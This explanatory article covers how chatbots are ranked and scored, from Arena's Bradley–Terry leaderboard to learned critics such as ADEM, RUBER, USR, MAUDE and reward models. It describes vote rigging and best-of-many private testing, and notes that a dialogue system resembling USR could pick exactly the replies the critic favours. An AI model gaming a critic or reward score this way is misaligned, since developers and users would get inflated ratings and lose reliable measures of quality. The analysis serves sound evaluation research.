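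The top two systems were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and both removed votes were upsets in which the second-placed version lost to systems ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have a large effect in the Bradley–Terry model because a vote's pull on a system's score is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a system has a 95% chance of winning, a defeat pulls its score down 19 times as strongly as a win pulls it up, because the differences are 0.95 and 0.05.

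Huang and colleagues were looking for the worst case, and removing two random votes would almost never change the order. The two versions of GPT-4 were also practically level, and they still are after millions more votes. In November 2026, Arena ranked them 283rd and 284th. Rankings of professional basketball teams have the same weakness, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed which team came first. The result is therefore a good reason to ignore which model is first when the gap is tiny, but a weak reason to distrust differences of 100 points.

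Changing first place on MT-Bench, the set of paired replies that Norman and colleagues used, required removing many more votes, 92 of 3,355 (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert raters and carefully designed questions made its ranking harder to change. But their MT-Bench data included only six systems, so the top two may have been further apart.

People can also cast dishonest votes. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the ranking. They also cite evidence that an attacker can recognise which system wrote a reply, and so get around the blind design. Since September 2025, Arena has removed the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

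### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can rise on the leaderboard without any dishonest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 systems and found that Arena let developers test several unreleased versions at once, under code names, and publish the score of only the one they chose to release. For January to March 2025, the paper counted ten such versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 systems.

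To see why this inflates scores, suppose that a developer submits ten identical versions of a system. Their measured scores will differ by luck. Against evenly matched opponents with well-established scores, the standard error of a score after $n$ votes is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. (For Carbon's 4,262 votes this gives 5.3 points, or a margin of about 10, which agrees with the published one.) After 1,000 votes it is 11 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so if the true score is 1,493,

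$$\text{expected best of ten} \approx 1493 + 1.54 \times 11 \approx 1510$$

In the November 22, 2026 ranking, a score of 1,493 placed fifteenth, and a score of 1,510 would have placed fifth. The next table gives the average gain from luck alone for other cases.

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
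| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other systems in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so nothing had gone wrong with the measurement. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the random error.

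The two sides disagreed more about the size of the benefit. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, reported in a summary, and about 50 points from 20 versions, reported in the main text. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, falling to zero as new votes come in after the release. The method behind the table gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure for the effect of luck is reasonable.

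Real versions differ, however. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger Aya system, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other systems ranked between them. If voters really prefer one version, new votes won't remove its advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best version, but that is only right if the version voters like best is also the best one to use.

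Singh and colleagues also objected that large developers received more data. Each vote on a system can give its developer a real user's message to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 systems with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. On some days, a single system from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of votes, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the smaller company Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best systems more often to make the site more pleasant to use. In its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena adds that it reweights the votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the scores.

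Reweighting can't undo what a developer learns from the messages. Singh and colleagues trained a small system on data mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. Its win rate on a test called ArenaHard was 23.5% with no Arena conversations and 49.9% with 70%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that a language model judges the replies, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training would have changed the votes of real people.

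Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Singh and several colleagues worked for Cohere, whose systems compete in the ranking. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so some of its potential customers are companies it ranks. Arena denied favouring them and said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for.

Arena has since acted on part of the criticism. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested system's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the system after its release. This addresses scores that were high by luck in private testing. But the 2026 policy still lets developers test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw versions. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of discarded versions.

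### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the new systems, had scored 1,417 on Arena (quoted in the software developer Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4*). The version people could download was different. Arena had no specific rule against testing customised systems, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the name. But Meta did not mention that the score didn't apply to the downloadable version, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes.

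Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. That version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the system was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the downloadable version, which AINews reports did worse than several older systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By November 2026 the downloadable Maverick was in 260th place.

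Luck can't explain the experimental version's high score. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives, as an example of its software, a basic Bradley–Terry ranking of votes that Arena released in July 2025, and the experimental version still came ninth. Voters preferred its replies to those of most other systems. More votes would have measured that preference more precisely, but they wouldn't have shown whether the replies were more accurate or useful. The earlier finding that winning votes was more strongly associated with formatting and length than with factual correctness is a reason to doubt that they were.

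### Adjusting for style

Arena tries to separate what a reply contains from how it looks by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model. With $P$ as the probability that A beats B, the adjusted model is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3 + \beta_4 x_4$$

The $x$ terms are the differences between the two replies in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The $\beta$ terms are the effects of these features, estimated from the votes together with the systems' strengths. If longer replies win more often whichever system writes them, $\beta_1$ will capture that advantage, and a system will no longer gain points merely by writing at length. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) describes a further adjustment for positive tone and emoji.

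The adjustment can remove credit that a system deserves, since a reply may be long because it answers every part of the question. It also misses any stylistic feature that its designers didn't include. A confident tone, which was associated with higher ratings and more missed errors in Hosking and colleagues' study, is not among the four original features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the votes are observational, so a cheerful tone might win because it tends to accompany better answers. An experiment that changed only the tone of a reply could test this. In August 2025, Arena returned to the unadjusted model for its search ranking after noticing that style affected search votes differently.

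Scores can also shift when Arena changes how it collects votes. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single system into contests between two randomly chosen ones, and since May it has counted those votes. The people in these chats have usually already exchanged messages with a system, and their requests tend to be longer and harder and to involve more programming. Arena found two new biases in these votes, one towards the reply on the left and one towards systems from the same company as the one the person had been talking to. It now adjusts for both, as it does for style. The second bias may partly be a reasonable preference for a reply that fits the conversation so far, in which case the adjustment also removes some real differences in quality from the scores.

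The text ranking appears under the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", but Arena (2026) classed 3,086,586 of the votes, or a third, as concerning software and IT. Voters also choose to take part, and Petrova and colleagues found that a system's rank could change by several places between age groups. A ranking based on whoever visits a website may therefore not match the preferences of the public, or of a particular developer's users.

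### Different tests, different winners

Fable 5.2 entered Arena's text ranking in seventh place but came first in the Intelligence Index, which combines results from fixed sets of tasks into one number. The index is produced by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The two rankings differ even more over Meta's Muse Wonder. Artificial Analysis gave it 44 points in November 2026, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, but it was fourth in Arena's text ranking, about 10 Arena points ahead of Fable 5.2.

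The rankings can both be right because they measure different things. Tests with known answers measure whether a system can do difficult things, even if nobody would enjoy reading its replies. They cover only the tasks that the testers chose, and developers can prepare for them. Arena's voters bring their own messages, including kinds that no test designer would have thought of, and they notice whether a reply is clear or tiresome. But the strongest systems all answer easy messages well, so additional ability won't win any votes on those. If a message is very hard, the voter may not be able to tell which answer is correct.

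Some users had noticed such a mismatch before. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former engineer at OpenAI and Tesla, became "a bit suspicious" of the ranking after a Gemini system took first place by a wide margin but did not do as well when he used it himself. Around the same time, he found that Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower, was one of the best systems for everyday work. One person's experience is weak evidence about what most users want, but it fits the idea that voters favour something other than usefulness for demanding work.

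Arena's use of votes and Artificial Analysis's use of tests doesn't fully explain the difference. Arena also uses votes to rank systems on building web pages, and Fable 5.2 was first there in the same week, with 1,824 points to 1,819 for Claude Opus 5.5. That lead is well within the margin of error, but the systems are further apart than in the text ranking. First and tenth place differed by 81 points, so the top system should beat the tenth about 61% of the time. In the text ranking, they differed by 26 points, which means a win rate of about 54%. Fable 5.2 had a clearer lead in Arena's ranking of agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. That ranking relies less on votes than on what users do, such as downloading the finished files or asking the system to try again.

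## How is a critic trained to imitate human ratings?

One option Kannan and Vinyals described was to collect human ratings once and train a critic on them to score every later system. Walker, Litman and colleagues had used the same idea twenty years earlier in *PARADISE* (1997), which proposed a formula that predicts how satisfied people will be with a spoken dialogue system.

### Predicting satisfaction from success and cost

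PARADISE applies to systems with a definite task, such as giving train times. Researchers list the information that the user and the system have to exchange, for example the two cities, the part of the day and the time of the train. After each conversation they compare what the two sides actually exchanged with what they should have. Kappa between the two is the measure of task success. Researchers also count costs, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings, and ask the users how satisfied they were. The formula is

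$$\text{performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ is task success and each $c_i$ is a cost. $\mathcal{N}$ converts each measure to the number of standard deviations it is above or below its average, so that measures in different units, such as seconds and utterances, can be added together. Linear regression finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that bring the formula's output closest to the users' answers.

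Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 16 users and two train-time systems. System A asks the user to confirm each detail separately, while system B moves on and lets the user object. In the example, the number of utterances drops out of the formula because it nearly duplicates the number of repairs. That leaves a weight of 0.40 on success and 0.78 on repairs. System A's success is 0.24 standard deviations above average, but so are its repairs, by 0.69:

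$$0.40 \times 0.24 - 0.78 \times 0.69 \approx -0.44$$

System B scores +0.44, although it completes the task less reliably. With only eight users each, the difference is not statistically significant.

Once researchers have the weights, they can stop surveying users. But Walker and colleagues warned against applying weights from one task or system to another. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests in which researchers fitted the formula to conversations from one real system and used it on another's. The formula worked much better on a system called TOOT than on one called ANNIE.

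Small talk has no task to complete, so PARADISE's measure of success can't be applied to it. A critic for open conversation has to predict ratings from the words of the dialogue.

### ADEM

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) introduced such a critic, ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model). It takes the conversation so far, a human reference reply and the reply to be scored, and predicts the score from 1 to 5 that a human rater would give.

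The researchers built the training data from 1,026 Twitter conversations, with four replies to each. Two replies came from dialogue systems that retrieved existing messages, one came from a system that generated new text, and one was written by a crowdworker to differ from the reference reply. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of all 4,104 replies. Each reply got only one score so that the budget could cover more replies. The researchers removed raters who failed attention checks or agreed too little with others, and the remaining raters had a median kappa of 0.63. In trial runs, they had also asked how specific each reply was, but raters hardly agreed about that (kappa 0.12).

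ADEM's encoder turns text into vectors using recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a list of numbers as they go. One network reads each message word by word and produces a vector for it. Another reads these vectors in order and produces a single vector for the conversation. A few thousand ratings are far too few to teach a network English, so Lowe and colleagues first trained the encoder as part of a dialogue system that predicted the next message in Twitter conversations, which requires no ratings. They then compressed its vectors from 2,000 numbers to 50 and left the encoder unchanged.

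The score comes from three vectors, $\mathbf{c}$ for the conversation, $\mathbf{r}$ for the reference and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for the system's reply:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbf{c} \cdot M\hat{\mathbf{r}} \;+\; \mathbf{r} \cdot N\hat{\mathbf{r}} \;-\; \alpha\right)$$

$M$ and $N$ are tables of 50 by 50 numbers that transform the reply's vector. A dot between two vectors means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The first product is large when the transformed reply points in the same direction as the conversation, and the second does the same for the reference. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ bring the initial scores into the range from 1 to 5. Training adjusts $M$ and $N$ to minimise the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are:

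$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \left[\text{score}(c_i, r_i, \hat{r}_i) - \text{human}_i\right]^2 + \gamma \lVert\theta\rVert_2$$

The sum is the total squared difference between ADEM's scores and the raters'. The last term, in which $\theta$ stands for all the numbers in $M$ and $N$, keeps those numbers small. Without it, ADEM could fit chance patterns in the data, because there are 5,000 of these numbers and only 2,872 replies in the training set.

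Before training, $M$ and $N$ leave the vectors unchanged, so ADEM only measures the similarity between them. At that stage, its rank correlation with the ratings was −0.09. After training, the correlation was 0.43 on 616 test replies, all from conversations outside the training set, compared with 0.05 for BLEU limited to runs of two words and 0.10 for ROUGE. Training on half of the ratings gave a correlation of about 0.40.

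BLEU had seemed better than this in Liu and colleagues' Twitter experiment, where its correlation was 0.36. But Lowe and colleagues found that the messages still began with speaker labels, which BLEU counted as matching words. Without the labels, the correlation was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

Each reply has only one human score, which limits how high any critic's correlation with the scores can be. If the raters' kappa of 0.63 roughly indicates how reliable their scores are, a perfect critic would reach a correlation of about 0.79, well above ADEM's.

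ADEM's average scores for the four sources of replies had a Pearson correlation of 0.954 with the raters' averages. This correlation is based on only four points, one of which is for replies written by people. With so few points, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in twenty.

Squared error also pulls ADEM's scores toward the middle of the scale. Suppose that replies of a certain kind get a 5 half the time and a 1 half the time. Predicting 3 for all of them gives an average squared error of 4, while predicting 5 gives 8. A critic that can't distinguish the good replies from the bad ones therefore does best by predicting 3. In one of the Twitter conversations, someone asks "were the oysters worth the wait?" The reply "they were!" got a 5 from the rater and 3.09 from ADEM. A vague reply that began "i'm not sure" got a 3 from the rater and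 3.41 from ADEM.

### Replies from a new system

A critic is most useful for scoring systems that didn't exist when people gave the ratings. Lowe and colleagues tested whether ADEM could do this by retraining it four times, each time leaving out all the replies from one source, and measuring its rank correlation with the human ratings of those replies.

| Source left out of training | Correlation on that source | Correlation on all test replies |
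|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by matching words | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Retrieval by neural network | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| System that composes replies | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| People | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.145 | 0.364 |

The smaller training set doesn't explain the low figures, because the correlation on all test replies was still 0.38 when the researchers left out a random quarter of the data. But the test explains some of the drop. ADEM can do fairly well on the whole test set just by scoring people's replies above a machine's, since people's are usually better, and this doesn't help when every reply comes from the same source. The fair comparison would be with a fully trained ADEM tested on each source separately.

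Lowe and colleagues concluded that ADEM could generalise to every source except the neural retrieval system. That conclusion was generous, because each source supplied only about 154 test replies and the correlation for the system that composed its own replies was not statistically significant either.

Ryan Lowe was more critical of ADEM in a 2019 retrospective on the site ML Retrospectives. He wrote that his team had also tested ADEM on the ratings from Liu and colleagues' study and found no correlation between its scores and those ratings. They had expected this for the Ubuntu conversations, but not for the Twitter ones. They attributed the result to differences in how the two studies had collected replies and ratings, and left it out of the paper. Lowe now thought the result "should have been a red flag".

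The Twitter part of that study had only about 100 replies, so it could have missed a weak correlation, but almost certainly not one of 0.43. Both studies used the same kinds of system, so unfamiliar systems are not a good explanation. ADEM may instead have learned the habits of the particular people who wrote and rated its training data.

One such habit was brevity. The crowdworkers who wrote the human replies earned little and kept them short. Human replies also got the highest ratings, so ADEM could score well by favouring short replies. The team had tried to prevent this by balancing the lengths in the training data, probably without complete success. A student later sent them ADEM's average scores for 84 replies of various kinds:

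| Kind of reply | Average score from ADEM |
|---|---|
| Relevant, short | 3.5 |
| Irrelevant, short | 3.5 |
| Relevant, long | 3.1 |
| Recorded human reply | 3.1 |
| General | 2.9 |
| Trash | 2.9 |
| Irrelevant, long | 2.7 |

Relevance made no difference to the scores ADEM gave short replies. The test was small and used handmade examples, as Lowe points out, but a critic of conversation should pass it. Other researchers then showed that small changes to a reply could distort ADEM's scores.

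Lowe also admitted that the team had handpicked the examples in the paper: two that showed ADEM doing well, including the conversation about the oysters, and one that showed it doing badly. ADEM had won a best paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, but Lowe knew of nobody who had used it to evaluate a dialogue system.

### Critics that need no ratings

Lowe blamed ADEM's failure partly on the small number of ratings. Other researchers avoided that problem by training critics without ratings. Their critics learn to distinguish the actual reply in a recorded conversation from one taken at random from a different conversation, which is nearly always unsuitable. Every recorded message can therefore serve as a training example. Because people wrote both replies, the critic learns to judge whether a reply fits the conversation, unlike a discriminator, which learns to judge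 whether a machine wrote it.

Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, trained a network in this way on about 1.4 million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese website. For a message $q$, its real reply $r$ and a random reply $r^-$, the loss is

$$J = \max\{0,\ \Delta - s(q, r) + s(q, r^-)\}$$

where $s$ is the network's score, between 0 and 1. The loss is zero once the real reply scores higher than the random one by at least the margin $\Delta$. With a margin of 0.5, for example, scores of 0.7 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.2, and scores of 0.7 and 0.1 give none.

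RUBER combines this score with a measure of how similar the reply's word vectors are to those of a human reference. Nine volunteers rated replies from two dialogue systems as bad, borderline or good. When Tao and colleagues averaged RUBER's two scores, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.49 for a system that retrieved its replies and 0.45 for one that composed them. The volunteers' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.50 and 0.47 on average. The trained network alone reached 0.43 and 0.42. It had never trained on replies from either system, and its correlations are much higher than ADEM's on unseen systems. But the languages, raters and scales were different, so this isn't a direct comparison.

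Some replies, such as "I don't know", fit almost any message. They appear among both the real replies and the random ones, so a network trained on equal numbers of each will give them a probability near 0.5 of being real. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) therefore uses this probability to measure how interesting a reply is. It also uses the probability to judge whether a reply follows from the conversation and whether it uses a given fact. To measure naturalness and clarity, USR hides each word of the reply in turn and uses a language model to calculate how probable that word was.

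USR, short for "unsupervised and reference-free", needed human ratings only for the formula that combines its separate measures. Mehri and Eskenazi had dialogue researchers rate 360 replies from conversations about interesting facts, on five qualities and overall. They then used regression to estimate how much each quality counted towards the overall rating. The weights varied from rater to rater, with one caring more about naturalness and another about the use of facts.

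The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with overall ratings on these conversations and 0.47 on a set in which people talked as invented characters. METEOR, the best of the older metrics, reached 0.34 and 0.25. On the second set, one of USR's separate measures scored slightly higher (0.48) than the combination. USR ranked whole systems in the same order as the human ratings on both sets, but there were few systems, and four of those in the first set were a single model with different settings for choosing words. Mehri and Eskenazi recommend USR for choosing between versions during development, but advise against using it to claim that one system is better than another. They especially doubt its scores for dialogue systems that resemble USR's own models, since such a system might choose exactly the replies that USR scores highly.

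Random replies also make easy bad examples, because most are about something else entirely. A critic that has only learned to notice a change of subject may accept a reply that is on topic but garbled. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, therefore gave their critic, MAUDE, a wider range of bad examples. Some were real replies with words shuffled, removed or repeated. Others were replies that a dialogue system had composed for a different conversation. The loss is

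$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln s(c, r) - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1 - s(c, \hat{r})\right)\right]$$

where $s$ is again a score between 0 and 1, $r$ is the real reply in conversation $c$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the bad replies $\hat{r}$. The loss falls as the real reply's score approaches 1 and the bad ones' scores approach 0.

MAUDE doesn't need a reference reply, so it can score a live conversation. Sinha and colleagues tested it on others' existing ratings of conversations with 28 versions of a chatbot, to avoid a survey that might favour their own critic. The rank correlation between MAUDE's scores and the human ratings averaged only 0.24 over eight questions. It was 0.73 for how inquisitive the chatbot was, 0.21 for whether it made sense, and −0.04 for whether it avoided repeating itself. MAUDE may have missed repetition between messages because the bad examples used to train it included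 replies with repeated words, but none that repeated an earlier message.

A critic trained without ratings learns only about the faults that its designers thought to include in the training examples. Nothing in RUBER's or MAUDE's bad examples would teach a critic to mark down a reply that fits the conversation but is false or unkind.

### Learning from comparisons

Reward models are critics that learn from pairwise comparisons. Developers use them mainly to train AI assistants, but also to select the best of several replies and to evaluate systems. Comparisons avoid one weakness of ADEM's data, since raters who differ in strictness can still agree on which of two replies is better.

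Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena does to rank systems, but here the strength belongs to a single reply, and a neural network calculates it from the text. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form. If $r(x, y)$ is the network's score for reply $y$ to message $x$, the difference $r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$ determines the probability $P$ that a rater will choose $y_c$ over $y_r$, as the difference in strength does for two systems.

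The loss for a pair in which the rater did choose $y_c$ is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln P = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r(x, y_r) - r(x, y_c)}\right)$$

If the two replies have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen reply's score is 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 points lower. Training therefore pushes the chosen reply's score up and the other's down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

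As with Arena's scores, only differences between a reward model's scores have meaning, and only when the replies answer the same message. A high score therefore doesn't show that a reply is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by how often it picks the right reply in new pairs, rather than reading its raw scores as amounts of quality. Two systems compared by average reward should also be given the same messages. If every rejected reply in the training pairs is obviously bad, the model may learn to recognise bad formatting but not subtle falsehoods.

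Some developers still train reward models on ratings. Of the six main reward models in *Poolwise* (2026), three learned from numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, and the other three learned from pairwise comparisons.

### How developers build reward models

Developers usually start with a trained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then continue training the model on pairs of responses. The starting model makes a big difference. On mathematics, Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat ones built on Llama models with 70 billion, because Qwen models are strong at mathematics.

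Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, argued that poor data had limited reward models. Many public sets of comparisons covered a narrow range of requests or had unchecked labels. The team collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million.

People took part only in the first stage of this selection, which covered about a million pairs. Annotators checked some of the pairs under detailed rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Several language models labelled the other pairs, using similar pairs that people had checked as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the people's labels. They then added up to eight similar pairs for each one the reward model got wrong. They added fewer for each one it got right, from four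 when its confidence was 60% to one when it was 95%. They repeated this cycle eight times.

The second stage was automatic. Reward models from the first stage selected the pairs whose labels matched their confident predictions, and language models handled the doubtful ones. Most of the 26 million labels therefore come from models that imitate people's choices, and any bias the models share could end up in the finished critic. Automation was attractive because paying people to compare 26 million pairs carefully would cost too much.

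Other developers train critics on users' follow-up messages. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI systems. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. A language model sorted the follow-ups by level of satisfaction. Dropping those that stayed neutral left 186,000 replies labelled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

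Four ordered labels call for a different loss. The network estimates three probabilities, that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and training compares each with the actual label. The reward is

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, which is the model's expected label. This number has a fixed meaning, unlike a score learned from pairwise comparisons.

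However, users sometimes react unfairly to a reply, for example by complaining when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a language model find and correct 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the smaller of their two reward models scored a proper refusal higher than the alternative in 90.4% of test pairs, compared with 28.5% without it.

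A reward model can also generate a written explanation of its ratings. The one used to train *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model from Nvidia, started as a language model with 235 billion parameters. Nvidia trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good verdicts on human preference data, including votes from Arena. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which uses the same kind of reward model, it reads the conversation and two replies, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each reply, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. It therefore resembles a judge with special training in human preferences.

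When a critic reads two replies together, their order may influence its verdict. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) handles this by showing each pair to generative models twice, in both orders, and averaging the results. A reward model that outputs one number per reply doesn't have this problem, and its scores also can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

*RMGAP* (2026) lists a further kind, the implicit reward model, which is a dialogue system trained on preferences. Its score for a reply depends on how much more probable that training has made the reply, so it needs no separate scoring network.

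For emotional support, where people want different things from a reply, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write the scoring criteria. The model reads the conversation and produces a rubric with a weight for each aspect of support. A judge then scores two replies on every criterion. The rubric writer earns a reward when its criteria favour the reply that people preferred:

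$$r = \sum_{d} w_d \sum_{i} \frac{1}{|C_d|} \tanh\left(\frac{s^{+}_{d,i} - s^{-}_{d,i}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $w_d$ is the weight of aspect $d$, $|C_d|$ is its number of criteria, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the judge's scores for the preferred reply and the other reply. The function $\tanh$ flattens large differences, so one criterion with a huge gap can't outweigh all the others. The parameter $\tau$ sets how soon the flattening begins. People can read the criteria and object to them, which they can't do with ADEM's table of numbers.

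### How researchers test reward models

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of replies in which one is known to be better. The model scores both replies, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better one scores higher. Guessing would give 50%. RewardBench, the first widely used set of such pairs, covers chat, safety and reasoning. By 2025 the best models scored about 95% on it.

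Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently do better on other tests than those scoring about 80%. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a starting model or had very similar training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results when developers used the models to train assistants.

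RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the correct reply looks plain and the wrong one looks polished, reveal a weakness that RewardBench missed. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, a Skywork model from before the new data scored 94.3% on RewardBench but 42.1% on these pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model had probably learned raters' preference for length and formatting from their choices.

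The next table compares an older reward model with two newer ones on five tests. Both newer models started from the same language model, Qwen3-8B, so they differ mainly in how their developers trained them. Each RM-Bench figure is an average over the benchmark's easy, normal and hard pairs.

| Test (accuracy, %) | INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | WildReward, 8 billion, users' reactions | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, 26 million pairs |
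|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 86.0 | 93.7 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| PPE, human preferences | 64.2 | 62.5 | 70.6 |
| PPE, correct answers | 64.4 | 65.6 | 75.1 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 66.0 | 73.4 |

The Skywork model beats one almost nine times its size on every test except RewardBench, which supports the argument that data had been the problem. WildReward is best seen as evidence that users' reactions contain a usable signal. It was trained on less than 1% as many examples as Skywork's model, yet it is less swayed by polished writing than the older model, though slightly worse at predicting what people prefer.

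Of these tests, the human-preference part of PPE comes closest to measuring how well a critic imitates raters. Even the Skywork model predicts only 70.6% of the choices. But only one person judged each pair, so some of the misses are cases where other people would have picked the same reply as the model. The remaining tests mostly measure whether the model picks a correct reply. A critic can do well on them by being right where raters would be wrong, so a high average is not evidence that it agrees with people.

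Malik and colleagues made the test harder by having the model find the one good reply among four. Most of the 1,865 messages came from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from having more bad replies to rule out. A model that ranks the good reply above any one bad reply 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. But the models also had difficulty with precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The best model's accuracy was 84.1% overall and 66.3% on these instructions.

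The test also includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and well above any wrong answer, which can't be tested using pairs with a single winner.

To test whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies to questions from standard tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The scores were much worse at predicting how well a reward model would work for training an assistant. All the reasonably good reward models usually gave similar results. But when the reward model and the assistant came from different model families or had trained on different kinds of message, even high-scoring reward models often failed to help.

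Newer language models may also have seen the answers to old tests during training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) left out RewardBench, RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench for this reason. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) still uses JudgeBench, RM-Bench and PPE, along with two other tests. JudgeBench's 620 pairs consist of replies by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, so a high score on it is evidence of how well a critic judges systems from that year.

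## Do critics work on systems they were not trained on?

A critic can fail on a system it was not trained on even if nobody is trying to fool it.

Suppose that a critic's training data come from two simple chatbots. Their ten-word replies are usually sensible, and raters give them an average of 4 out of 5. Their 30-word replies tend to wander off the subject, and these average 2. Training pushes the critic to predict the ratings by whatever means it can, and length is much easier to detect than sense. It may therefore learn the rule

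$$\text{score} = 5 - \frac{\text{words}}{10}$$

which gives the right average for both kinds of reply. Then someone builds a system that can write a coherent paragraph. Raters give its detailed 30-word replies a 4 and its curt ten-word replies a 2, while the critic does the opposite. If 80% of the replies are long, the raters' average is 3.6 and the critic's is 2.4. The critic still works as well as ever on the two old chatbots. Something similar probably happened to ADEM, which favoured short replies and did poorly on sources missing from its training data.

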